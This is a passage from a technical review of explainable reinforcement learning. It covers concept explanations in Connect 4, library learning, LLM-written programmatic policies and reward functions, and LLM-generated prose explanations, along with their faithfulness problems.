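In Connect 4, players drop tokens into columns and try to line up four. The explanations for this game use five concepts. A move can win the game, block an opponent's win, strengthen control of the centre, create three in a row, or create three in a row that the opponent has already blocked. Simple tests on the board determine which concepts apply, and experts wrote one fixed sentence for each combination. For example, an explanation might be that the agent plays column 4 to control the centre and create three in a row.

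The system turns moves and sentences into vectors and trains two networks to place matching pairs close together. For a new move, it returns the nearest sentence, which was correct 88% of the time in Connect 4 and nearly always in Lunar Lander. In Connect 4, the board tests already give the right concepts, so the networks would be more useful in tasks where nobody can write such tests.

In a study with 75 people, participants played Connect 4, watched a trained agent with or without explanations, and then played again. Those who read the concept sentences improved significantly more than those who saw no information, only the agent's moves, or the estimated values of the moves. In Lunar Lander, with 105 participants, the concept sentences alone did not help. People improved significantly only when the system left out less urgent concepts and combined repeated explanations, such as those for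 several consecutive steps that all corrected the craft's tilt.

These results show that people can learn to play better from the sentences, but not that the sentences give the agent's reasons. The board tests describe what a move achieves, so an agent that blocks a win by accident while pursuing another plan would get the same sentence as one that meant to block it. The sentences are more closely linked to the agent's reasons when the concepts also affect training. Das and colleagues gave an agent extra rewards for moves that matched a concept, and it learned Connect 4 faster than an agent rewarded only for the final result.

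### Learning new primitives

Library learning tries to reduce the work of designing a vocabulary. It starts with a small language and adds commands that prove useful. In *Learning of Generalizable and Interpretable Knowledge in Grid-Based Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2023), Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi adapted a system called DreamCoder to recordings of trained agents. They tested it on a navigation task and on small versions of the Atari games Asterix and Space Invaders. DreamCoder repeats three steps:

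1. Search for programs that reproduce short sequences of the agent's actions.
2. Look for fragments that recur in these programs, and turn a fragment into a new command if this makes the library and the programs shorter overall.
3. Train a neural network to predict which commands are likely to help with a new sequence, and use it to guide the next search.

For example, suppose ten programs contain the same six-word fragment for following a wall, for a total of 60 words. Defining the fragment as a new command takes about six words and using it ten times takes another ten, so the total falls to about 16. The next search can then use a single command for following a wall, so it can find programs that would otherwise have been too long. The library is also a partial explanation, because it shows which patterns recur in the agent's behaviour.

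More commands do not always help. Each one adds another option at every point in a program, so a library full of rarely used functions can slow the search. In *Unveiling the Decision-Making Process in Reinforcement Learning with Genetic Programming* (2024), Eberhardinger and colleagues evolved programs to imitate trained agents, with and without a library. The library made the results worse in some cases.

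New commands also have no names, so a person has to read each function's code and decide whether it means "follow the wall" or has no simple meaning. Delfosse and colleagues raise a similar objection to earlier rule learners, which invented their own predicates and so made the rules harder to interpret. They still list automatic predicate discovery as future work for NUDGE, because otherwise people must think of every useful predicate in advance.

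A library built this way can only combine what the original language provides. It could use Karel's commands to learn "walk to the wall" as a loop that moves while the way ahead is clear. It could not learn to detect a marker two squares away without moving, because none of the five perceptions contains that information.

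## Language models that write the policy

The methods described so far get their knowledge of a task from a trained network, the reward, or the person who designs the vocabulary. A language model can supply some of this knowledge instead, because its training text includes a lot of code and many descriptions of games and machines.

In most of the systems below, the language model proposes programs, a simulator runs them, and their returns determine which ones are kept. Unlike an oracle policy, the language model needs no training on the task, so it can propose whole programs for a game it has never played. Many of these programs are bad, but rejecting one takes only a few test episodes.

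### Starting the search from a guess

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search*, used the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo on the ten Karel tasks from the previous section. Their system, LLM-GS, works as follows:

1. Describe the robot's commands, the map, the goal and the reward to the model in plain English.
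2. Ask for a short Python program that uses only those commands and no variables, together with a translation into the Karel language.
3. Also translate the Python by fixed rules, and repair small slips such as missing brackets.
4. Collect 32 programs, run each on 32 versions of the task and sort them by return.
5. Start hill climbing from these programs, best first. Stop when a program earns the maximum return or after one million program evaluations.

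Having the model write Python first helps because it has seen far more Python than Karel code. When it wrote Karel directly, only 30% of its programs for Snake and 45% of those for StairClimber would run. Writing Python first raised these figures to 99% and 89%.

The number of variants k that the search tries at each step grows over time:

log₂ k = (1 − r) · log₂ 32 + r · log₂ 2048

Here r rises from 0 to 1 during the search. After 1,000 programs it is 0.5, so k is 256. A bad first guess needs a wider search than a good one, which may need only a few small repairs. When k was fixed, 32 worked best on CleanHouse and 2,048 on DoorKey. Eight versions of the schedule performed about equally well, so its exact shape matters little.

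On five tasks, the best of the model's first programs already scored at least 0.95. On DoorKey it scored 0.63. One of the programs for that task reads, in simplified notation:

```
while noMarkersPresent:
    if frontIsClear: move
    else: turnLeft
pickMarker
turnLeft
while noMarkersPresent:
    if frontIsClear: move
    else: turnLeft
putMarker
```

The two loops match the two stages of the task, finding the key and finding the goal. But the robot turns only at walls, so it circles the edge of the room and can miss a key in the middle. Hill climbing kept the two stages and improved the navigation. LLM-GS solved DoorKey after about 500,000 programs, while ordinary hill climbing had not solved it after a million. By the end of the search, LLM-GS was significantly better on eight of the ten tasks, all except Harvester and CleanHouse.

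GPT-4 could not replace the search. It revised its own DoorKey programs over five rounds, using their returns or traces as feedback, but the improvement levelled off within two rounds.

### Keeping the useful parts of weak programs

A program that fails as a whole may still contain a useful piece. Moraes, Sadmine and colleagues, in *InnateCoder* (2025), collect such pieces before the search begins:

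1. Give the language model a description of the task and the grammar of the domain-specific language (DSL), and ask for 100 programs for Karel or 120 for MicroRTS, a small real-time strategy game.
2. Cut each program into all its grammatical parts. For example, "if b then c1 c2" yields the whole statement, b, c1, c2 and "c1 c2".
3. Run every part that can issue actions on the same few hundred states. If several parts choose the same actions throughout, keep only one.
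4. Start hill climbing from a random program and create 1,000 variants at each step. To make a variant, replace a random part of the program, using a stored piece 60% of the time and new random code 40% of the time.

The researchers used GPT-4o in both domains and Llama 3.1 405B in MicroRTS, and ran each method 30 times. InnateCoder often needed far fewer games than plain hill climbing. Pieces cut from random programs did not give the same benefit. They helped on two Karel tasks but made the search worse in MicroRTS. The benefit therefore came from what the language model wrote, not just from having a library of pieces.

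The researchers also played nine of the finished MicroRTS programs against the winners of three earlier competitions. People wrote two of the winners, COAC and Mayari. The third, RAISocketAI, is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives win rates in per cent, counting a draw as half a win.

| Source of the pieces | COAC | RAISocketAI | Mayari | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
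| GPT-4o | 54 | 36 | 71 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 | 44 | 70 | 58 | 57 |
| Both | 70 | 73 | 46 | 63 |

Performance improved as the number of pieces increased to about 5,000, and it did not fall with 30,000. Replacing GPT-4o with the older GPT-3.5 did not reduce performance either, so a model may be able to write good pieces even if it can't write good programs.

In InnateCoder, the best complete program from GPT-4o did poorly on every task, even though GPT-4 Turbo's first guesses did well in LLM-GS. One likely reason is that the two studies used different versions of Karel. Walking into a wall makes the robot turn around in LLM-GS but ends the episode with a negative reward in InnateCoder, so scores from the two studies are not comparable.

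### Evolving controllers with pictures of their mistakes

Both systems still rely on a hand-designed language. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, let the model write ordinary Python. Their system, MLES, also shows the model how earlier programs behaved. It keeps a pool of 16 programs, each with a one-sentence summary of its strategy, a score and a picture of a run. In Lunar Lander, the picture overlays transparent frames of the descent. In Car Racing, it is a map of the track with the car's path and what the car could see at regular intervals. Each new program comes from one of four requests:

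- write something quite different from two existing programs
- find the idea that two programs share and build a new program on it
- describe the picture, explain what went wrong and change the logic
- describe the picture and change the program's numbers

The main runs made 2,000 requests to GPT-4o-mini, which cost about $0.42 for Car Racing. PPO and DQN, the neural network methods, trained for the same number of episodes. The table gives averages over five runs. In Lunar Lander, a score above 1 means every landing succeeded. In Car Racing, the score is the percentage of the track covered.

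| Method | Lunar Lander, training | Lunar Lander, test | Car Racing, training | Car Racing, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written starting program | 0.63 | 0.65 | 17.8 | 17.6 |
| DQN | 1.02 | 0.51 | 79.8 | 71.7 |
| PPO | 1.03 | 0.85 | 99.2 | 94.5 |
| Same search without pictures | 1.05 | 0.78 | 89.8 | 79.3 |
| MLES | 1.09 | 0.82 | 98.1 | 96.4 |

MLES and PPO scored similarly on both tasks. The Lunar Lander comparison slightly favours MLES, because MLES selected programs by the score in the table, which rewards saving fuel and landing safely, while PPO trained on the game's standard reward.

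The paper's ablation seems to show a much larger effect of the pictures than the table does, because removing the two requests that use pictures also removed every request to improve an existing program. The Lunar Lander score fell by 42% to 0.629, exactly the score of the starting program, so the search had made no progress. The search without pictures kept requests to improve existing programs and reached 1.05, so the pictures themselves added only about 0.04 on Lunar Lander. They added about 8 points on Car Racing.

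The starting program mattered more for the weaker model, GPT-4o-mini. Without one, it reached 0.67 on Lunar Lander, while GPT-5-mini reached 1.01 and covered the full track in Car Racing. MLES doesn't need a DSL, but a person still has to design a useful picture for each new task.

### A reward function as the explanation

The programs above explain how an agent acts. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, look for what an expert is trying to achieve. This is called inverse reinforcement learning, because it starts from behaviour and infers the reward. GRACE writes the reward as Python code:

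1. Show the language model states from an expert's runs, and ask for several functions that give each state a score.
2. Measure how well each function separates the expert's states from those of a random agent.
3. Show the model one of the better functions with states that it scored badly, and ask for a correction. Keep the best functions and repeat.
4. Train a neural network policy on the best function. If necessary, add the states it reaches to the non-expert examples and start again.

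The measure in step 2 is

f(r) = average of log D(s) over expert states + average of log(1 − D(s)) over other states

D(s) = e^r(s) / (e^r(s) + π(a|s))

where π(a|s) is the probability of the action under the current policy. If that probability is 0.5, a reward of 2 gives D = 0.94 and a reward of −2 gives D = 0.21. A function therefore does well if it gives expert states high rewards and other states low ones.

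GRACE used about 2,000 model calls per task on four simulated robots in MuJoCo. The table compares the returns of policies trained on GRACE's rewards with those of PPO trained on the true reward. GAIL and AIRL also infer a reward, but represent it as a neural network. Both used 200 expert runs.

| Robot | True reward | GRACE, GPT-4o | GRACE, Qwen3-Coder-30B | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
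| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

GRACE did worse than the neural rewards on Humanoid, perhaps because the model reasons poorly about long lists of numbers. In BabyAI, a set of gridworld tasks with written instructions, a single GRACE reward function for many tasks led to a success rate of 92%, compared with 95% for the true reward and 31% for GAIL. In the single-task tests, GRACE used eight expert runs per task, while GAIL used 2,000.

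The AndroidWorld test used three tasks in a phone's clock app, with 28 expert runs in total. GRACE's rewards perfectly separated expert states from other states on held-out data. The paper reports the trained agents' results only as a learning curve averaged over the three tasks.

For example, a reader can see that the reward function for setting a timer gives 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 for entering the right digits in order, and 100 for the exact time. If the target is five minutes, the digits are 500, so typing the first 5 raises the reward from 0.2 to 0.43. A reader can also find the hidden assumption that an instruction without a number means one minute. But the function does not explain which buttons the agent presses or why, because the trained policy is still a neural network.

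The inferred goal can also be wrong. When the task was to open two doors in a fixed order, GRACE often wrote a reward that ignored the order. If every expert run opens the doors in the right order and no counterexample opens them in the wrong order, a reward that ignores the order fits the data as well as one that requires it.

### Coding agents in 2026

The main experiments with LLM-GS, InnateCoder and MLES used models from 2024, and newer models need less help. In *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (October 2026), a coding agent edits a program, tests it in simulation and diagnoses problems by itself. The paper reports that this was effective without a separate search algorithm. By contrast, GPT-4's revisions of its own Karel programs soon stopped improving them.

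*Code to Control* (September 2026) used 120 model calls in total to write programs for six Atari games. In all six, the programs outscored PPO trained for 100,000 steps, which is a short run for PPO. With much more training, PPO caught up on some games, but the programs stayed ahead on half.

Newer systems need fewer predefined skills. Earlier programs for humanoid robots called skills such as walking or grasping from a library. *HuGo* (September 2026) gives the language model only a description of what the robot observes and which commands it accepts. A separate low-level policy carries out those commands, so the system still depends on some prior skill.

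A language model could also choose every action itself, but each decision would need a model call. *AutoHarness* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write complete policies for 16 one-player text games. Compared with GPT-5.2 playing directly at a high reasoning setting, the programs did better on three games, worse on five and equally well on eight. The GPT-5.2 experiments cost about $640, while running the programs cost almost nothing.

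Some of this work also records how a program was developed. The agents in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), from November, write programs for cooperative games such as Overcooked and have a ledger for logging their experiments. The finished code does not show which alternatives an agent tried, but a reader can find them in such a record.

### Comments that contradict the code

A generated program chooses the agent's actions, so it cannot misdescribe them, but its comments can.

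In the MLES study, 20 computer science graduates read generated policies, said they understood them and found the comments particularly helpful. Nobody checked whether they could predict what the programs would do. The best Lunar Lander program, as printed in the paper, contains these lines, slightly simplified:

```
if either leg touches the ground:
    angle_todo = 0    # Maintain upright position priority
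```

The side engines, which keep the craft upright, fire only when `angle_todo` is above 0.15 or below −0.15. Setting `angle_todo` to zero turns them off, so the program stops correcting the craft's tilt at this point.

The program's summary also lists lower thresholds for quicker decisions, but the threshold for the side engines rose from 0.05 in the hand-written starting program to 0.15. The summary may refer to an intermediate version, but a reader cannot tell that from the finished program. Other numbers changed too, so the craft now starts correcting a tilt at about 0.09 radians instead of 0.1, but does not correct rotations up to 2.5 times as fast as before.

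A comment in the best Car Racing program describes gradually increasing the throttle on straights, but the code resets the throttle to zero at every step and then adds 0.05, so it stays at 5% once the car is moving at a speed of 1 or more. Another comment describes reducing the throttle in bends, but at the same speeds, a steering value of 0.6 gives a throttle of 40%, eight times the value on a straight.

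GRACE's reward for Hopper has a similar error:

```
reward += min(0, state[0]) * 2    # Bonus for negative feature 0
reward -= max(0, state[0]) * 2    # Penalty for positive feature 0
```

If the feature is −0.3, the first line adds −0.6, which is a penalty. Together the two lines push the feature towards zero from both sides. Someone who reads only the comments would conclude that the expert prefers negative values. The code also refers to features by number, so readers need the simulator's documentation to know what each one measures.

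In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model writes policies for multiplayer games, and the prompt can include an explicit request for detailed comments and a description of the intended strategy. Such text may help the search even if it is inaccurate. In MLES, removing the one-sentence summaries lowered the score by 5% on Lunar Lander and 10% on Car Racing. But the intended strategy can differ from what the code does, so a reader who wants an explanation has to check the description against the code.

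Longer programs are harder to follow. LLM-GS limits Karel programs to 44 symbols, so a person can trace one by hand. Ordinary Python has no such limit. GRACE's timer reward runs to about 220 lines, and about 60 of them only extract the time from the phone's screen.

### Recalled or found

A language model's training data may include solutions to well-known benchmarks. MLES balanced the pole in CartPole for all 500 steps from ten difficult starting positions, even when it was given no initial program. Controllers for CartPole are so common online that this result alone is weak evidence of how well the method would do on an unfamiliar task.

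For Lunar Lander, the researchers started the search from the sample controller in the game's public source code, so the model did not need to recall a solution. The search produced the improvement from 0.63 to 1.09, but the best program keeps the sample controller's structure, so much of its design came from the people who wrote the game.

Liu, Yu and colleagues checked in three ways whether their language model was recalling solutions from its training data. That data ended in December 2023, before anyone had published optimal programs for the four harder Karel tasks. When they asked GPT-4 to list the ten tasks, only one of its answers resembled a real task. They also invented two tasks, and LLM-GS again learned faster than hill climbing. The new tasks are the strongest evidence against recall, since a model can reproduce code without being able to name the paper it came from.

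Moraes and colleagues argue that if the model had memorised solutions, its complete programs would have performed well, but they performed badly. This makes it unlikely that the model recalled whole solutions, but it could still have recalled useful pieces of programs, which are what InnateCoder uses. They also say that no MicroRTS programs were online before Llama 3.1's training data cutoff, which they date to December 2021. Meta's documentation gives the cutoff as December 2023, which weakens this second argument.

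On 14 of the 17 existing BabyAI levels, agents trained with GRACE's rewards did at least as well as agents trained with the true reward. GRACE was also tested on three new levels. On two of them, even agents trained with the true reward almost never succeeded, so those two levels are little help in judging GRACE. On the third, where the agent has to open the door that matches a key, agents succeeded 35% of the time with GRACE's reward and 79% with the true reward. GRACE may have done better on the existing levels because its language model recalled them from training, but the new levels may also just be harder.

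Newer coding agents may not need to remember a game from training. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), agents such as Codex and Claude Code read the environment's source code and write a policy from it. They can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game this way, but they need the source code, which is rarely available outside simulations.

A program explains the agent equally well whether the language model recalled it or found it, because the agent follows the same code either way. The difference matters to an engineer who wants to use the method on a machine that nobody has written about, where the model can't rely on recall.

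## Language models that explain an existing policy in prose

The methods below do not change the agent's policy, unlike the program-writing systems in the previous section. The language model only writes text for the reader, so readers cannot detect a false explanation from the agent's return.

These methods need a language model and either a policy or recordings of its behaviour. They differ in what they show the language model: a path through a decision tree, a written record of the agent's actions, the output of other explanation tools, or a situation with the agent's action left out.

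### A path through a decision tree

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, copy the policy into a tree and let the language model see only the part of the tree that concerns one decision:

1. Fit a decision tree to the policy with DAgger.
2. Follow the tree from the top to a leaf for the state in question, and list the tests along the way.
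3. Turn the tests into plain sentences with a template.
4. Put the sentences into a prompt with the agent's action, a description of the environment, a note on how to read the tests and a few sample explanations.
5. Ask the language model why the agent took the action.

The paper describes the method as needing only observed states and actions. But DAgger also has to query the policy, so log files alone would not be enough.

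The most detailed tests use a search-and-rescue gridworld, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats the victims underneath. "Rescue" agents deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them, while "Search" agents explore every room first. If an engineer walks past visible rubble and the decision path tests only whether rooms are unexplored, the language model can infer that the engineer is exploring and ignoring the rubble for now.

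The researchers wrote these behaviours by hand, so they knew the reason for each move and could check GPT-4's explanations against it. The table gives the percentage of explanations that identified the right strategy and how often GPT-4 could then predict the agent's next action. In the "recordings" columns, GPT-4 saw sampled states and actions instead of a path. Each figure covers 20 states.

| Behaviour and situation | Strategy: path | Strategy: recordings | Strategy: neither | Next action: path | Next action: recordings | Next action: neither |
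|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, distant target | 70 | 75 | 25 | 80 | 65 | 55 |
| Rescue, target one step away | 100 | 75 | 90 | 40 | 75 | 65 |
| Rescue, ambiguous | 90 | 60 | 70 | 85 | 80 | 80 |
| Search, distant target | 90 | 40 | 20 | 95 | 60 | 65 |
| Search, target one step away | 100 | 70 | 40 | 80 | 45 | 50 |
| Search, ambiguous | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 5 | 30 |

In the ambiguous states, both behaviours lead to the same current move but different next moves. Without a path, GPT-4 tended to assume that the agents were rescuing people. It never identified the Search agents' strategy in these states, even with recordings of their actions.

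When the agent is about to reach its target, the path contains little about what the agent will do afterwards. Zhang and colleagues give this as the reason for the 40% in the second row. The explanations were also less reliable about details than about strategy. For Search agents with a distant target, 90% of the explanations named the right strategy, but only 25% named the right goal.

In a separate study, 29 university students watched part of a run, predicted the agent's next move, read an explanation and predicted again. With the tree-based text, the odds of a correct prediction were 4 times those with no explanation, 14 times those with text based on recordings, and 18 times those with the templated list of tests. The tree-based text did about as well as explanations by a human expert.

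These ratios suggest that predictions were worse with either the text based on recordings or the list of tests than with no explanation. The list contains the same information as the tree-based text, so the language model must have helped by interpreting it.

### Recordings put into words

SySLLM summarises the whole policy instead of explaining one decision, and it needs only recordings of the agent. *From Actions to Words*, the 2026 version of the SySLLM paper, and its 2025 predecessor describe the following steps:

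1. Run the agent for several episodes, 50 in most of the experiments.
2. Turn each observation and action into a sentence, for example that the agent faces a locked door and has a key to its left. Store the sentences with the rewards.
3. Give this text to GPT-4 Turbo with a description of the task, and ask for a summary of the agent's behaviour. If the text is too long, summarise it in parts and then summarise the summaries.
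4. Generate ten summaries, and turn each into a vector that represents its meaning.
5. Average the vectors, rank the summaries by their distance from the average and keep the fifth closest.

The last step selects a typical summary, which is a compromise because summaries near the average tend to be general and those further away more specific. No step checks the summary against the recordings.

Hand-written rules produced the sentences in step 2. These rules are primitives because they determine which features of the environment appear in the language model's input.

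Tests of SySLLM used agents in MiniGrid, a set of gridworlds, and Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft. One MiniGrid agent could see only a 3×3 area while it looked for a key and a door. According to SySLLM's summary, the agent follows the wall on its right and reacts only to nearby objects.

To check SySLLM's summaries, graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning watched a two-minute video of each agent and wrote their own. The researchers split the summaries into separate points and calculated two scores. Recall is the share of the experts' points that SySLLM's summary contained, and precision is the share of SySLLM's points that the experts accepted. A partial match counts as half. If the experts accept seven of ten points, partly accept two and reject one, precision is 0.8.

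Across eight agents, recall averaged 0.840 and precision 0.839. Precision was about a sixth below a perfect score, though the paper describes the results as showing minimal hallucination. The experts also judged the points against a short video, so they could confirm what the agent appeared to do but not why.

The user study compared SySLLM's text summaries with clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the scene-selection method from an earlier section. The researchers recruited 200 people and kept 192 after excluding those who failed attention checks or finished too quickly. Participants watched a two-minute video of an agent, then rated both kinds of summary. The text scored higher on all eight questions, and 75.5% of participants preferred it.

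In the second task, each participant saw only one kind of summary and had to match it to one of three short videos. Participants did better than guessing with both kinds, and the difference between the kinds was not significant for any of the three agents. The odds ratios were 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39, so the direction of the difference varied between agents. For the agent with the 3×3 view, people who read the text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

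### Answers from other explanation tools

TalkToAgent, the system by Kim and colleagues, divides the work of answering a user's question among several language models:

1. A coordinator reads the question and selects a tool and its settings, such as the time interval.
2. If the tool needs new code, a coder writes it and an evaluator checks that it matches the request. When the code fails, a debugger suggests corrections.
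3. The tool runs and produces a graph.
4. An explainer receives the graph, a guide to reading it and a description of the system, and writes a short answer.

The tools answer three kinds of question. The first estimates Shapley values to show which features influenced an action. The second simulates what will happen after the action, and divides the expected return by source of reward and by time:

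Q(s, a) = expected value of Σ Σ γᵗ · r(t, k)

where r(t, k) is the reward from source k at time t. This forecast comes from a simulator, so it shows the likely consequences of an action and not what the agent's own value function predicted.

The third kind of tool compares the agent with an alternative, which can be another action, another style of behaviour or a new rule-based policy. For a style such as "more conservative", the system smooths the agent's actions:

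new action = previous new action + α · (agent's action − previous new action)

Suppose a pump runs at 2 volts and the agent raises it to 4. With α = 0.3, the alternative controller moves to 2.6 volts, then 3.02, and so on. The system simulates both controllers so that the user can compare the results.

Kim and colleagues tested TalkToAgent on four connected water tanks, where the agent controls two pumps to keep the lower tanks at set levels. They wrote 90 questions and repeated the test ten times. GPT-4.1 chose the right type of tool for 97.5% of the questions when the prompt included examples, and for 96.6% without them. The smallest model was right for 85.0% without examples.

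These figures measure the choice of tool, not the truth of the answer. The researchers assessed the answers themselves and ran no user study. Users see the graph beside the text, so they can check statements such as "the second tank's level error mainly drives the first pump".

A simpler approach always gives the language model the same type of tool output. Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, supply a state, an action and a score for each feature's influence. They compared three ways to produce explanations for CartPole and Lunar Lander:

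- Prompting asks the model to reason step by step and explain the action.
- Tree search repeatedly criticises and rewrites an explanation, scores each version and keeps the best.
- Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of explanations.

Step-by-step prompting often led to reasoning errors. In larger models, tree search improved on prompting, raising logical soundness by an average of 23% and agreement with the feature scores by 17%. Fine-tuning helped smaller models more, with gains of 58% and 52%. However, the tree search also rewards fluent writing, which can make a false explanation more convincing.

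### Training an explainer on readers' guesses

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, train a language model to write explanations from which a reader can work out the agent's action. The explainer doesn't see the action, so it cannot simply repeat it. After initial training on sample explanations, the method works as follows:

1. Show the explainer the states, actions and rewards that led up to a decision, but hide the decision itself.
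2. Ask it to explain what the agent will do and why.
3. Give the explanation to three other language models, and record how likely each thinks every possible action is.
4. Train a reward model to predict these probabilities, using only cases where the readers favoured the correct action.
5. Reward each sentence by how much it raises the predicted probability of the true action, with a bonus at the end if the explanation leads to the right action.
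6. Use these rewards to train the explainer, and repeat the process.

For example, if a sentence raises the probability of the true action from 0.25 to 0.60, it earns a reward of 0.35.

In StarCraft battles, GPT-4o identified the agent's action from 76.4% of the explanations. The figure was 64.0% when training used the three readers' judgements directly, and 58.2% with only the initial training. After the researchers masked explicit mentions of the action, GPT-4o still identified it from 74.3% of the trained explainer's explanations. Human readers also did better with its explanations than with those from two other training methods, but they were reading about maths problems, not an agent's actions.

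Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that the reward model can recover human judgements from the noisier judgements of language models. They claim that its distance from human judgements is at most

ε + L · √|A| · |σ − σᵣ|

where ε is its error in fitting the language models' judgements, σᵣ is the noise in those judgements, σ is the noise that the reward model starts from, |A| is the number of actions and L is a constant. If σ = σᵣ and the fit is perfect, the bound is zero. The reward model would then have to match the human judgements and the noisy ones at the same time, although the two differ. The bound therefore cannot hold as printed, and the case for the reward model rests on the experiments.

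The reward also doesn't depend on whether the explanation gives the agent's actual reasons. If a unit retreats and the explainer writes that the unit is badly damaged, a reader will predict the retreat correctly. The explanation receives the same reward whether the policy responded to the damage or to the number of enemies nearby.

### Persuasive but false

The main objection to all these methods is that a fluent explanation can be convincing without being true. A language model can find a plausible reason for almost any action, and many different policies could produce the same recorded behavior. Readers may accept a reason that had nothing to do with the agent's choice.

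The student study supports this. Participants marked the statements they thought were false, but their marks were not significantly related to which statements were actually false. They rated the recording-based text about as helpful as the tree-based text, although the recording-based text led to much worse predictions. In interviews, some said they had noticed that the explanation did not match the agent's strategy but accepted it anyway because it could have been true of another policy.

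A SySLLM summary can describe a strategy that the agent does not have. One test agent chose its actions in Crafter at random. Its summary correctly reports that it achieved little, but also describes its behaviour as predictable and criticises it for not learning from past failures, although a random agent cannot learn. This summary still had the highest precision of all eight, 0.929, perhaps because the criticisms fit what the experts saw in the video.

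Participants in SySLLM's user study also read more into the text than the method could support. One told Admoni and colleagues that the summary explained why the agent turned unexpected corners. Another concluded that the agent's code used a maze strategy of always turning right at a wall. The agent was a neural network, and the language model received only a record of its behaviour, which gave no evidence of such code.

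Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations may not reflect how the policy works, but argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful. People predict what a pet will do without knowing how its brain works. This is a good defence when the reader wants to predict ordinary behaviour, but it is weaker when an investigator needs to know the cause of a crash, or when conditions change and the policy's real reason would lead to a different action from the one the explanation suggests.

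A better language model would probably make fewer mistakes about the environment. But if two policies behave identically in the recordings for different reasons, no summary of those recordings can show which one the agent has. To find out, someone would have to query the policy in new states or examine its weights.

### Exact answers from a model checker

Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, test whether language models know the facts about an environment that an explanation might rely on. They use environments small enough for a model checker, a program that analyses every reachable state. The test works as follows:

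1. Calculate V(s), the highest probability of reaching the goal from each state, and Q(s, a), the same probability after a given action.
2. Generate questions from a fixed list, such as which action is best, which of two states is safer, or whether any state in a group is a dead end.
3. Score the questions for difficulty and keep the hardest.
4. Ask the language model for an answer in a fixed format and compare it with the exact result.

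Suppose a robot on a slippery grid has a 0.8 chance of reaching the goal after moving right, 0.5 after moving up or down, and 0.1 after moving left. If a question asks for the best action, only "right" is correct. If it asks for a full ranking, "up" and "down" may come in either order. The difficulty of a best-action question is one minus the share of actions that are optimal, so it is 0.75 here.

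The researchers tested three models in seven environments, including river-crossing puzzles, job scheduling and dam control. On the harder questions, Qwen3.5 scored 0.85, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.70 and the much smaller Gemma 3 1B scored 0.43, below the 0.51 for random answers. Selecting hard questions had only a modest effect overall, but it made Gemma 3 1B's weakness easier to see, since on randomly chosen questions that model did about as well as random answers.

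The best model, Qwen3.5, scored 0.99 on the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, but only 0.59 on job scheduling, where random answers scored 0.53. A model can therefore have a high average score even though its explanations in some environments would be based on little more than guesses.

These questions concern the best possible behaviour, not that of a particular agent. A language model that correctly identifies the best action could still give a false reason why an agent took it, and a badly trained agent may not take it at all. Gross and Spieker say that the same approach could check claims about a specific policy, since a model checker can also analyse the environment under that policy. Their experiments did not include this.

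### A disguised environment

When explaining an agent's behavior in a popular test environment, a language model may also rely on what it learned about that environment in training. For example, it may describe how Lunar Lander agents usually crash instead of how this one crashed.

In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* (September 2026), Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues tested this by disguising Lunar Lander. They collected 44 failed landings and asked GPT-5, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 to explain each from the last part of the run. In the disguised version, they removed every mention of Lunar Lander and reversed the order of the state's features, but kept the recorded events the same. GPT-5 then graded all the explanations, using human-written ones as the reference for correctness.

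Correctness fell for GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 and rose for DeepSeek-R1. The explanations from the first two models were no less convincing, scoring the same or better on the other measures, such as helpfulness and coherence. These results suggest that GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 relied partly on what they already knew about the game, while DeepSeek-R1 made more use of the recordings.

The differences were modest, and GPT-5 graded its own work along with the others'. The disguise also removes useful context. Even a person who had never seen Lunar Lander would find a crash harder to explain without knowing that the numbers describe a spacecraft, so lower correctness does not prove that the models had memorised their explanations. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues add that the models may still have recognised the game.

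The researchers also added each environment's full documentation to the undisguised prompts for Lunar Lander and FrozenLake. This made the explanations worse overall, mostly because they became longer and followed the instructions less closely. Correctness improved only for Llama 3.2.

### Explanations turned back into rules

Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, test an explanation by converting it into rules and running them. Their system answers questions such as "When will you tilt the antenna up?" from a database of recorded steps. A language model only translates the question into a database query. The rest works as follows:

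1. Divide each feature into levels such as low, medium and high.
2. Retrieve the steps in which the agent took the action, and group similar ones.
3. Drop rare combinations of levels, then list the features that have the same level throughout a group.
4. Write the explanation with a template that joins features with "and" and groups with "or".
5. Turn each group's conditions into a rule for the action, and give the rule a weight.
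6. Run the rules as a policy. In each state, choose the action with the highest total weight, or use the nearest rule if none applies.

The weighting that worked best is

weight = (steps where the condition holds and the agent took the action) / (steps where the condition holds)

If a condition holds in 200 steps and the agent pushes left in 150 of them, the rule for "left" has a weight of 0.75. Without the weight, a reader might think the agent always pushes left under that condition.

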